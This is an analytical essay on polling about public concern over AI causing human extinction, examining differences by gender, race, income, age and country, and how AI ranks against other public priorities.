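Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation with roots in the effective altruism movement, thought YouGov's question was ambiguous. Someone who says they are "very concerned" about extinction might mean that they think it is likely, that it would be terrible, or that they often worry about it. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities recruited 2,444 American adults through the opt-in panel Prolific and asked separately about likelihood and everyday worry. It then used a statistical model to estimate answers for people with different combinations of age, sex, race, income, education and party, and adjusted the results to match the national population.

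The figures were much lower than YouGov's. An estimated 9 per cent of adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22 per cent within 50 years. Seventy-two per cent worried only a little or not at all in daily life about AI's negative effects, which suggests that much of the concern people express when asked is shallow. When respondents had to choose the most likely cause of human extinction, 4 per cent chose AI and 42 per cent chose nuclear war.

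Respondents also guessed what share of other Americans thought extinction by AI within 10 years was at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18 per cent, twice the share who said they thought so themselves. Respondents might have hidden a belief they found embarrassing, or they might equally have guessed badly, and Rethink Priorities could not tell which.

Everyday worry about AI varied little between groups, though the small differences slightly support the critics' view. People with no more than a high school education were a little more likely not to worry at all, and the share who worried a little, as opposed to not at all, rose slightly with income. Men also seem to have been somewhat more likely than women to choose AI as the most likely cause of extinction, but very few people of either sex did. The worry question was also about negative effects in general, and Rethink Priorities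 found that worry correlated more strongly with expecting AI to do more harm than good than with believing it might cause extinction.

A later study also suggests that demographics matter little. Travis M., writing for Clearer Thinking, a website that publishes psychological research and tools, surveyed Americans in October 2025 about 16 worries related to AI. A model based on respondents' characteristics explained only 8 per cent of the variation in their overall concern. Being a woman was associated with slightly more concern, and political alignment had no significant effect. Most of the 16 worries were not about extinction, so the result is only indirect evidence about who worries about extinction.

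Polls from September 2026, after a summer of security incidents and public warnings from people inside AI companies, give much higher totals. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38 per cent very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned. Quinnipiac has traditionally dialled random telephone numbers rather than relying on panel volunteers.

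However, opinion may have changed less than the jump from YouGov's 45 per cent in April suggests, because the polls differed. "Could potentially threaten" is a weaker claim than "will cause the end", so more people can worry about it. Only about 2 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion, whereas 18 per cent of YouGov's were unsure, and excluding those people would raise YouGov's figure to 54 per cent. Quinnipiac's respondents were also more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity (52 per cent) than about AI agents doing so on their own (33 per cent), so some of the 73 per cent may be worried mainly about what people will do with AI.

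From 13 to 15 September, the research firm Public First polled 2,064 adults online for Politico, asking about risk rather than concern. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. About 61 per cent of Republicans and 70 per cent of Democrats gave one of these three answers. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

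### Could the worry still be concentrated among rich white men?

When polls ask Americans about their concern, the results count against the concern claim. Men and women worry about extinction to a similar degree, the strongest worry is more common among Black and Hispanic Americans than among white Americans, and people with high incomes or degrees are the most likely to say they are not concerned. All these breakdowns come from opt-in panels, and those by race and income come mainly from one poll of about 1,100 people, so the direction of the differences is more reliable than their size.

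The crosstabs take one trait at a time, so the averages for men, for white people and for the well-off could hide unusually high worry among white men with high incomes. But other people in high-income households would then have to be unusually unworried. Suppose white men make up 35 per cent of people in households earning over $100,000, and 70 per cent of them are concerned about extinction. For the income group as a whole to average 43 per cent, only about 28 per cent of the others in it could be concerned. Those others are mostly women and people of colour, and in the poll as a whole at least 45 per cent of women, of Black respondents and of Hispanic respondents were concerned. These polls contain no evidence that women and people of colour in high-income households are far less worried than others of their sex or race.

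## Gender and income gaps in general attitudes to AI

In YouGov's April 2026 poll, American men and women were about equally likely to worry that AI will end the human race, but they differed much more over its general effects on society. Thirty-nine per cent of men expected these to be positive, compared with 23 per cent of women. The gap by income was wider, with 44 per cent of people with family incomes over $100,000 expecting positive effects, compared with 24 per cent of those under $50,000.

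The table gives these and other answers from the poll as percentages of each group.

| Answer | Men | Women | Under $50,000 | Over $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effects on society will be positive | 39 | 23 | 24 | 44 |
| AI's effects on society will be negative | 40 | 50 | 47 | 37 |
| AI's effects on my own life will be positive | 37 | 24 | 25 | 44 |
| AI's effects on my own life will be negative | 24 | 33 | 29 | 24 |
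| I feel hopeful about advances in AI | 28 | 19 | 19 | 34 |
| I feel scared | 19 | 27 | 23 | 22 |
| I feel concerned | 45 | 49 | 45 | 51 |
| I trust AI to provide accurate information | 53 | 42 | 42 | 55 |

### Are the gaps really wider than on extinction?

The gender gap is probably larger in general attitudes to AI than in concern about extinction. Men were 16 points more likely than women to be optimistic about AI's effect on society, with a margin of error of about 7 points after allowing for YouGov's uneven weights. The closest equivalent on the extinction question is being not concerned, and men were only 5 points more likely to give that answer. The difference between the two gaps is 11 points, with a margin of error of about 10. That margin is probably too wide, because it is calculated as if different people had answered the two questions. The gap in pessimistic answers also falls,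 from 10 points on society to 1 point on extinction, though chance could just about explain a fall of that size.

The evidence is weaker for income. Richer people were 20 points more likely to expect AI to have good effects on society, and 14 points more likely to be unconcerned about extinction. The 6-point difference between those gaps is within its margin of error of about 14 points, so the income gap may not be any smaller for concern about extinction.

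Polls about AI in general are a poor guide to who fears a catastrophe, because the groups most negative about AI can be less worried about extinction. Among white respondents, 48 per cent were negative about AI's effect on society, compared with 39 per cent of Hispanic and 30 per cent of Black respondents. The 18-point difference between white and Black respondents is well outside the margin of error of about 11 points. But Black and Hispanic respondents were more likely than white respondents to be very concerned about extinction.

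Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) confirms the gender difference with a better sample of 5,119 adults from Pew's national panel, surveyed in February 2026. Twenty-two per cent of men and 11 per cent of women expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, while 36 per cent of men and 43 per cent of women expected a negative one. Men were about evenly split on whether AI would affect them personally for better or worse (29 per cent positive, 27 per cent negative), but women were about twice as likely to expect a negative effect as a positive one (33 against 17 per cent). Women were also more likely than men to think AI was advancing too quickly (68 against 58 per cent).

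A 2026 Fox News poll of voters found a similar difference by income. Fifty-four per cent of voters in households earning $100,000 or more had a favourable opinion of AI, compared with 43 per cent of all voters. Among women without a college degree, 60 per cent had an unfavourable opinion.

### Women, men and uncertain gains

The most direct test of why women are more sceptical of AI is a study by Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, first presented as *Risk and the Gender Gap in Attitudes toward Artificial Intelligence* and published in PNAS Nexus in January 2026. They thought the gap might exist because women dislike uncertainty more than men do, or because women have more to lose from AI in the jobs they hold.

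According to Caltech's *New Study Examines Gender Differences in Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence Risk*, the researchers collected their data in November 2023 from YouGov's opt-in panel. The 3,049 respondents, from the United States and Canada, rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they agreed that the risks of generative AI outweighed its benefits for themselves and their communities. Women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38, so women's average was about half a point, or 11 per cent, higher. Euronews (2026) misreported this as women being about 11 per cent more likely than men to say the risks outweighed the benefits. Both averages were just below the midpoint, so even women did not, on average, lean towards agreeing.

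To measure attitudes to risk, the researchers asked people to choose between a guaranteed $1,000 and a 50 per cent chance of $2,000. Both options pay $1,000 on average, so choosing the guaranteed money shows a preference for certainty. More women than men chose the guaranteed $1,000. One question about money is a crude measure, because $1,000 matters more to people who are short of cash, which gives them good reason to choose the guaranteed money.

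The researchers used education as their main measure of exposure, reasoning that graduates can adapt more easily when technology changes their work. They also ran analyses using estimates of how much AI could affect each occupation.

Attitudes to risk explained the gender gap in perceived AI risk better than exposure to AI at work did. The Brighter Side of News' *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds* reports that men and women who would take a gamble over guaranteed money saw about the same risk in AI. Women saw more risk than men only among people who preferred the guaranteed money. By contrast, ScienceBlog's *Why Women View AI with Greater Caution than Men* notes that women saw more risk than men with the same level of education. Fortune (2026) adds that women saw more risk than men both among people whose jobs AI is likely to complement and among those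 whose jobs it could automate. If the threat to women's jobs were the main cause, the gap should have been much smaller among people whose work AI is likely to help.

It is also unclear whether women are more exposed to AI than men. The OECD found that men and women face roughly the same occupational exposure overall. Women hold more of the clerical jobs, where exposure is high, but fewer of the most exposed jobs, such as scientist, engineer and chief executive. High exposure can also mean that AI makes a worker more productive, so men and women could be equally exposed but face different risks.

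### What the experiment can and cannot show

People who avoid gambles may differ from other people in many ways, so Borwein and colleagues also ran an experiment. Each respondent read about a company considering generative AI and the chance that this would create more jobs at the company than it destroyed. The researchers varied that chance from 100 per cent to 30 per cent and asked how far people supported the company's plan.

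When a net gain in jobs was certain, men and women supported the plan about equally. As the chance of a gain fell, support fell among both, but faster among women. At a 30 per cent chance, women's support averaged 2.63 on a five-point scale and men's 2.98. Women's support for government intervention also rose as the chance of a gain fell, while men's barely changed.

There was no gap when job gains were guaranteed, so the gap can't be explained by women disliking AI as such or distrusting companies that use it. It also can't be explained by women thinking job losses are more likely, since the researchers told everyone the odds. The remaining explanation is that men and women respond differently to the same odds, and attitude to risk is an obvious possible reason.

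Women might have withdrawn their support faster because they care more about lost jobs, or expect to be the ones who lose them, rather than because they dislike uncertainty. Lowering the chance of a net gain from 100 to 30 per cent makes the outcome less certain, but it also makes the plan worse on average. A cleaner test would keep the average number of jobs the same and vary only how unpredictable the result was. For example, one group could read about a plan that would certainly create 100 jobs, and another about a plan with an even chance of creating 200 or none.

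Magistro suggested in Northeastern Global News' *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* that the difference partly reflects boys being pushed more towards mathematics and science as they grow up, and the historical exclusion of women from technical fields. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

The study's results are also weak evidence about fear of catastrophe, because the rating question covered risks of every kind and the experiment dealt only with jobs at one company. In YouGov's poll, women were not clearly more worried about extinction than men. Nobody knows how likely extinction is, so we would expect a clear gap if women disliked uncertain dangers of all kinds more than men do.

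### Sixteen separate worries

Another way to look for a gender gap is to ask about specific dangers. In *Study Report*, the long account of Clearer Thinking's October 2025 survey, Travis M. gives results for each of 16 worries. The 403 American participants rated each worry from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned). A regression related each person's average rating to twelve traits, including age, education, household income, social class, politics and religiosity.

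Only two of the twelve traits had effects that were both statistically significant and large enough to matter. Women were more worried than men (coefficient 0.25), and people who described themselves as more spiritual were more worried than others (0.12). Income and social class had no such effect, whereas YouGov's poll found a wide income gap. The sample was small enough to miss a modest effect. All 16 items were also dangers, so participants could not express hope about AI, which is where the rich and the poor differ most in YouGov's results.

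Three of the items come close to catastrophic AI risk:

- **Superintelligence** meant an AI that far exceeds human abilities and gains the power to shape civilisation, perhaps harmfully. About half the participants also read a longer description, which warned that such a system could end all life on earth. This worry came 13th of the 16, though its average was still above 2, the level for "somewhat concerned". More spiritual people worried about it more (a correlation of 0.20), and the report lists no gender difference.
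- **Ceding control to AI** meant people gradually losing their say over decisions and the future. It came seventh, and the report lists no link with any of the traits.
- **Autonomous weapons** came sixth. Women were more worried about them than men, with a correlation of 0.17, and so were more spiritual people (0.25).

The only other item with a listed gender difference was inequality caused by AI, also with a correlation of 0.17. The absence of superintelligence from the list fits the idea that the gender gap fades on the danger of losing control to AI, but it is weak evidence because Travis M. listed only correlations stronger than 0.15. The correlation for superintelligence could have been 0.14, which is practically the same as 0.17, since the margin of error with about 400 people is roughly 0.1 either way.

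*The social anatomy of AI anxiety* measured something closer to fear of an AI takeover. Among 1,151 people, women scored slightly higher than men on fear of "cybernetic revolt", or machines turning against humans (3.10 against 2.95). The difference is about an eighth of a standard deviation, and because the paper compared nine kinds of anxiety, chance could easily produce one result that strong. Men scored slightly higher on fear of losing their jobs to AI, which fits poorly with the theory that women are more sceptical because their jobs are at greater risk.

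### Use, knowledge, trust and "not sure"

Men may be more positive about AI because they use it more. People who haven't used it tend to be more negative. In a March 2026 poll, YouGov (2026) found that 62 per cent of those who had seen AI in use but never used it expected mostly or entirely negative effects on society, compared with 47 per cent of all Americans. Using AI may make people more positive about it, but people who dislike AI may also avoid using it.

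The difference in chatbot use between men and women is too small to explain the whole gap in optimism about AI. Pew found that 50 per cent of men and 47 per cent of women had used chatbots by February 2026, down from an 11-point gap in 2024. Daily use still differed more, at 27 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women. Even if every daily user were optimistic and nobody else were, this would produce only a 7-point gap in optimism, but Pew's gap was 11 points on AI's effects on society and 12 on its personal effects. If half of daily users and 15 per cent of everyone else were optimistic, the difference in daily use would account for about 2.5 points.

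The gap also predates the current chatbots. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported that men saw significantly less risk than women in driverless cars, AI medical diagnosis and AI in general. There is also a gap among students, who are keener on AI than the public. In a British survey described in King's College London's *AI and the future of work* (2026), 47 per cent of students thought AI was positive for the country, compared with 28 per cent of the public. The share was 58 per cent among male students and lower among female students.

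Knowledge looks like an even weaker explanation. Fifty-five per cent of men told Pew they had heard a lot about AI, against 41 per cent of women. But in Clearer Thinking's survey, people who said they knew more about AI were no more or less worried than others. Reading longer descriptions of the dangers raised average concern by only 0.14 points on the five-point scale, which could be chance. Self-reported knowledge also partly reflects confidence, and men may be more willing to call themselves well informed.

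Men trust AI more to give accurate information, by 11 points in YouGov's poll. That could be why they expect more good from it, but people who like AI may well answer both questions favourably without one opinion causing the other. *Exploring perceived AI substitution in future accounting frameworks*, which drew on 512 people in a narrow professional field, found that women were more anxious about AI than men even though both trusted it almost equally.

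Some apparent gender differences in trust arise because women answer "not sure" more often than men. Twenty-seven per cent of men and 20 per cent of women trusted AI to make ethical decisions, but almost equal shares distrusted it (64 per cent of men and 63 per cent of women). The remaining 9 per cent of men and 17 per cent of women were unsure.

The same tendency doesn't explain the gap in optimism about society. Only 9 per cent of women and 6 per cent of men were unsure. Among the rest, 41 per cent of men and 25 per cent of women were optimistic, which is still a gap of 16 points.

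Attitude to risk has the best support of these explanations because it is the only one backed by an experiment. But that single experiment, from 2023, was about jobs, and the other explanations could each contribute a little.

### Why richer people expect more good from AI

Income groups differ mainly in how hopeful they are about AI. In YouGov's poll, people with family incomes over $100,000 were much more likely than those under $50,000 to feel hopeful about AI (34 against 19 per cent) and excited (24 against 14). The higher-income group was about as likely to feel scared and, if anything, more likely to feel concerned. By contrast, women were less hopeful and more scared than men.

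A plausible reason is that richer people expect to gain more from AI. They were 19 points more likely than the lowest income group to think it would be good for their own lives. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* found that people generally expect AI to raise company profits, while few expect workers to benefit through higher wages or more hiring. People who own shares or run a business would have more reason to welcome that than people who live on an hourly wage. This is a guess, because no survey here asked about share ownership.

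Education could explain part of the income gap. Forty-two per cent of graduates expected AI to have good effects on society, compared with 25 per cent of people without a degree. Graduates tend to earn more, and the poll's crosstabs can't separate the effect of a degree from the effect of income.

### Why the gender gap might shrink on extinction

None of these surveys tested why men and women differ less on extinction than on AI in general, so any explanation is conjecture. One possibility is that answers to general questions reflect hopes as well as fears, and men are more hopeful, while the extinction question leaves out AI's benefits. In both YouGov's and Pew's polls, men and women differ more about AI's good effects than about its bad ones. In Borwein and colleagues' survey, women were 6 or 7 points more likely than men to say they didn't know what AI's benefits were.

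This can't be the whole explanation. The older American research on hazards also asked only about danger, and white women still saw more of it than white men did. Clearer Thinking's survey asked only about dangers too, and women were more worried than men.

Extinction may also differ from other AI risks because it would kill everyone. Women have particular reasons to worry about AI that widens inequality or discriminates in hiring, but no particular reason to worry more than men about extinction. This explanation fits the gender difference on inequality in Clearer Thinking's results. It fits the difference on autonomous weapons less well, and it doesn't explain why Black and Hispanic Americans are more often very concerned about extinction.

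Alternatively, women may tend to worry more about extinction than men, but men's greater familiarity with AI could offset this if familiarity increases worry. Comparing men and women who have heard the same amount about AI would test this.

Finally, a dislike of risk may affect people's answers only when there is something to gain. Borwein and colleagues asked people whether to accept a gamble with a possible benefit, whereas YouGov asked only how concerned they were about a disaster. A pollster could test this by asking whether people would accept a small chance of human extinction in exchange for AI that cured most diseases. If men and women differ because of their attitudes to risk, more women than men should refuse, even though both report about the same concern when YouGov asks about extinction alone.

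## What people rank first when they can choose

Critics can still argue that only rich Western men make extinction a priority, letting it influence their votes, donations or careers. On this view, other people may say extinction worries them when a pollster describes it, then not think about it again for a year. To test this, pollsters have to make people choose between problems, or let them name their own.

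### Believing in the danger without giving it priority

The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Its article *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27 per cent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6 per cent put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two.

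These figures imply that about 2 per cent of voters both thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two issues. Roughly 7 per cent of those who thought extinction likely put AI in their top two, compared with 5 or 6 per cent of everyone else. Rounding makes these estimates rough, but thinking extinction likely seems to have made little difference to whether a voter treated AI as a leading issue. Most voters who put AI in their top two didn't think extinction was likely, and were presumably concerned about something else, such as jobs.

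White men are roughly a third of American voters, so even if that 2 per cent were all white men, which the headline figures don't rule out, they would make up only about 6 per cent of white male voters.

AI ranks even lower when people name problems in their own words. For Gallup's *Consumption Habits* (2026), interviewers telephoned a random sample of 1,200 adults between 1 and 19 July and asked them to name the country's most important problem. Twenty-eight per cent named the government or poor leadership, 12 per cent immigration and 11 per cent the cost of living. Less than half a per cent named the advancement of computers or technology, the category most likely to include AI. That is fewer than six people, too few to compare by gender or income. The category had not risen above 1 per cent in any month since January.

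Surveys give a very different impression when they only ask people whether they agree with a statement. According to *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), 72.4 per cent of respondents in a 2023 American survey agreed that AI safety was one of the most important issues in the world. In the same survey, 47.9 per cent agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction and 57.2 per cent that humanity would be able to control powerful AI, so at least 5 per cent must have agreed with both. Those two beliefs aren't strictly contradictory, but the overlap suggests that some people agree rather easily. People can also agree that AI safety is important without having to rank it above other issues.

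Even on this easier kind of question, there is no sign that elites care more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two surveys that used wording from the Center for AI Safety's statement. In July 2023, 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Harvard students don't represent rich white men well, and the surveys differed in timing and method. Still, if mainly elites worried about extinction from AI, we wouldn't expect agreement to be so much lower at Harvard.

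### Who picks AI as a likely cause of extinction

In August 2025, YouGov asked people in nine Western countries to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. Depending on the country, 9 to 16 per cent chose robots or AI, while 53 to 65 per cent chose nuclear war.

The United States was at the top of the range for AI. YouGov interviewed 1,128 adult US citizens between 14 and 16 August, and 16 per cent chose AI, placing it fifth after nuclear war (55 per cent), climate change (34), a pandemic (26) and an asteroid (22). The breakdown by group is the most direct test of whether rich white men rank AI higher than other people do. The table shows the percentage of each group that chose each of three causes.

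| Group | Number of people | AI | Nuclear war | Climate change | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 488 | 16 | 57 | 33 | 9 |
| Women | 640 | 17 | 52 | 35 | 11 |
| White | 721 | 16 | 57 | 33 | 7 |
| Black | 145 | 17 | 45 | 34 | 21 |
| Hispanic | 178 | 20 | 50 | 43 | 11 |
| Family income under $50,000 | 450 | 15 | 48 | 29 | 14 |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 292 | 16 | 59 | 38 | 8 |
| Over $100,000 | 242 | 21 | 58 | 37 | 6 |

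Men and women chose AI about equally often, with a gap of one point. The margin of error on that gap is about 6 points after allowing for YouGov's weights, so the poll could have missed a moderate difference, but probably not a large one. More men than women chose asteroids (27 per cent against 17 per cent), a gap well outside its margin of error.

Black and Hispanic respondents chose AI more often than white respondents, by 1 and 4 points, but the margins of error on those comparisons are about 9 points.

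Income is the only trait where the results lean towards the critics. People with family incomes over $100,000 were 6 points more likely to choose AI than those with incomes under $50,000. In YouGov's later question about concern, the poorest group was 6 points more worried than the richest. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reports that voters in households earning under $50,000 were among the most concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans (59 per cent, against 52 per cent of all voters). The priority claim predicts that poorer people will say they worry more but richer people will be more likely to rank AI as a leading threat.

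The evidence for that pattern is weak, though. The six-point income gap has a margin of error of about 8 points, so chance could have produced it. With about 540 people in each income group, the margin would have been about six points. Poorer respondents were also more likely to answer "don't know", so they chose fewer threats of any kind. Among people who gave an answer, 22 per cent of the highest income group and 17 per cent of the lowest chose AI.

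YouGov doesn't give a separate figure for white men with high incomes, and the poll probably included too few of them for a precise estimate. They could therefore choose AI considerably more often than other Americans without the published results showing it. YouGov's first poll on concern about extinction, in April 2023, had more than 20,000 respondents. A ranking question put to that many people could show whether these men choose AI more often.

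Differences by age and region were clearer. Twenty-one per cent of adults under 30 chose AI, compared with 11 per cent of those aged 65 and over. Twenty-five per cent chose it in the Northeast, but only 11 per cent did in the West, which includes Silicon Valley. Both gaps exceed their margins of error, though they are only two of many comparisons.

Respondents also compare AI only with other possible causes of human extinction, not with everyday problems. Someone who considers extinction almost impossible can still choose three causes.

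### Extinction compared with other dangers from AI

Surveys can also measure priority by making people choose between dangers from AI. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

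Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling. On average, a person saw each message three or four times, alongside different messages. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from giving every message a high score, which is easy to do when rating messages separately.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The paper's abstract slightly overstates this result by calling it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". People aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to inequality, women responded more than men to messages about children, and messages about weapons appealed most to Trump voters and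 the oldest respondents.

Trippenbach and colleagues do not report that existential risk did noticeably better among men, the result we would expect if it were a priority for men but not women. They mainly discuss differences by age, sex, parenthood and voting, so they provide little evidence about race or income.

The experiment measured how well messages persuade people to act, which isn't quite the same as what people care about. Three badly written messages could give a theme a low score. One message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality did so poorly that it lowered the average for mental health. The scores are also relative, so existential risk could come last even if people found all six themes compelling. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also concern catastrophe, did better than those about existential risk. People may respond more to a familiar cause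 of mass death than to the general idea of extinction.

Trippenbach and colleagues take the risk of extinction seriously, but they want campaigners to build support for regulation by talking about everyday harms. The result suits that strategy. It is also consistent with a 2025 survey by the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach and Scala work. The foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, and they ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

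### Does reading about extinction make people care less about present harms?

Critics also fear that talk of AI causing extinction distracts people from its present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people from the volunteer panel Prolific. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

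Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines and opening passages about existential risks from AI, another read about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, and a third read about benefits. The control group read nothing. To keep the writing consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

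Reading about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing it. Compared with the control group, ratings rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. If reading about existential risk had distracted people from immediate harms, these ratings should have fallen.

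One result pointed towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction. But in the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, which chance could easily explain. Ratings of how likely the immediate harms were didn't fall in either experiment.

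The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. They can't show what happens after years of such coverage, or how funders and lawmakers respond to it.

### Why a danger can rank low

Priority questions are a better guide than concern questions to what occupies people's minds, but a low rank doesn't mean that people consider a danger unreal or unimportant, or that only a narrow group fears it. In YouGov's American poll, 34 per cent chose climate change as a likely cause of extinction, and more than half chose nuclear war. When Gallup asked people to name the country's most important problem, only 1 per cent named the environment, pollution or climate change, and 2 per cent named war in general or the fear of it.

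One reason is that Gallup asks about the most important problem facing the country "today", which almost rules out a disaster that someone expects in 2050. Someone who thinks AI might kill their grandchildren could still correctly name food prices as the biggest problem today.

Another possible reason is that extinction seems unlikely. Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated existential risks as less likely than immediate harms but similar in impact. Human extinction should surely have more impact than misinformation, so they may not have thought hard about the scale. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that AI will cause extinction over the next 50 years. If the risk is spread evenly, that is about one in a thousand each year. The voter has good reason to want strict safety rules, but will almost certainly have rent to pay next month.

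Daily problems also leave less room for other concerns when people can choose only a few. *Inflation Tops US Voter Concerns, National Debt Near The Bottom* (Rowland, 2026) reports a poll in which voters chose their top three issues from a list. The share choosing inflation rose from 37 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. Voters who add inflation to their three often have to drop another issue, even if it worries them as much as before. In the same article, the opinion researcher Karlyn Bowman says the national debt ranks low because it is abstract and people don't think about it in their daily lives, whereas everyone feels price increases. AI catastrophe is probably also abstract to people and something they don't think about in their daily lives.

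Concern about prices was unusually high in the autumn of 2026. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) found that 74 per cent of Americans were very concerned about petrol and energy prices, up from 43 per cent in January, before the war with Iran. Half were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, which ranked below energy, food, healthcare and housing.

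Trippenbach and colleagues also suggest psychological reasons: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger they have never experienced. These ideas are plausible and come from research on other subjects, but according to the paper, nobody has directly tested them on messages about AI.

Control of AI gets much more support when people rate goals separately instead of ranking them. Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* describes an autumn 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Few thought either major party was better at handling AI. That may be another reason AI ranks low in election polls,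 since voters can't easily use an issue to choose a candidate if they see no difference between the parties on it.

AI's low rank may not last. Gizmodo reported in spring 2026 that AI stood 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters, but had risen more than any other. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that by the November elections, AI data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters. But when CBS News asked voters to pick their most important issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. Opposition to a local data centre is also a poor measure of fear of extinction, since CBS's earlier polling linked it to worries about the environment and local resources.

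## Surveys on dangerous AI in Africa, Asia and Latin America

American polls can show whether worry about AI catastrophe is found mainly among men, white people or the rich, but not whether it is found mainly in the West. To test that, pollsters have to ask the same question in rich and poor countries. Several have done so, though they usually asked about AI's dangers in general.

Five surveys since 2023 cover a usefully wide range of countries. The French insurer AXA (2023) and the polling company Ipsos questioned almost 20,000 people in 15 countries for AXA's yearly report on future risks. In August 2024, the Elders, a group of former political leaders, commissioned a poll of 10,659 people in the United States, South Africa, Brazil, India and Indonesia, which their *Existential threats* summarises. *Click, Trust, Rule* (Hampson, Samson and Simpson, 2025) presents an Ipsos survey of 13,515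 internet users in 16 countries, carried out in February and March 2025.

GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment*, published in May 2026, draws on an online survey of 31,960 people in 33 countries and territories, conducted in July and August 2025. It gives results only for Gen Z, the generation born from the late 1990s onwards. The British research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and Zhang and Johnson described the results in *AI becomes a top global concern* (GZERO Media, June 2026). All five surveys therefore predate the security incidents of July to September 2026.

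| Survey | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AXA, 2023 | Is a break from research into AI and other disruptive technologies necessary? | 70% said yes |
| The Elders, 2024 | Is AI a significant threat? (The summary gives no exact wording.) | 60% said yes |
| Hampson and colleagues, 2025 | How far do you trust various forms of AI, including superintelligence? | 40% trusted superintelligence |
| GlobeScan, 2025 | How serious a global problem are "the dangers of artificial intelligence"? | 12% to 40% of Gen Z said "very serious", depending on the country |
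| Public First, 2026 | What are your top concerns for the next five years? (The article gives no exact wording.) | Just over a third chose AI development |

### The missing extinction question

None of these questions mentions human extinction. AXA came closest when it asked people who had picked AI as one of their top risks for their reasons. The most common reason was that advanced AI might emerge and threaten mankind's existence. AXA lists this reason first for both the public and the risk experts it surveyed separately, and 34 per cent of those experts chose it. The follow-up question excluded people who hadn't picked AI as a top risk, so the answers don't show how common the fear is in any country.

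Pollsters have rarely asked about extinction in more than one country. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling* indexes 1,785 poll questions from 50 countries by subject. In its August 2025 edition, one of the two groups of questions specifically about extinction covered one country, and the other covered two. A broader group, on extinction or catastrophic risk, had 13 questions from ten countries, with average agreement of 49 per cent. Another, on superintelligence and loss of control, had 12 questions from ten countries, with average agreement of 62 per cent.

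Those averages combine differently worded questions from different places, so they can't show whether people in poorer countries worry more or less than people in richer ones. That comparison would require separate results for each country on the same extinction question, which none of the five surveys provides. The surveys can show only whether people outside the West see AI as a serious danger of some kind.

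### Young people in 33 countries

GlobeScan's figures allow the best comparison between richer and poorer countries because everyone answered the same question and the firm published a result for each country. In India and the United States, 40 per cent of Gen Z respondents called the dangers of AI very serious, the highest share in the survey. Indonesia and South Africa followed at 39 per cent. China was near the bottom at 13 per cent, level with Italy and just above Japan and Thailand.

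The next table averages these figures by World Bank income group and by region. Every country counts equally, whatever its population. Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Australia, Canada and the United States appear only in the income rows.

| Group | Countries and territories | Average "very serious" (%) | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 17 | 24 | Japan, 12 | United States, 40 |
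| Middle income | 16 | 27 | Thailand, 12 | India, 40 |
| Africa | 5 | 29 | Morocco, 20 | South Africa, 39 |
| Latin America | 5 | 29 | Brazil, 23 | Mexico, 33 |
| East, South and South-East Asia | 9 | 23 | Japan and Thailand, 12 | India, 40 |
| Europe | 9 | 21 | Italy, 13 | Poland, 31 |

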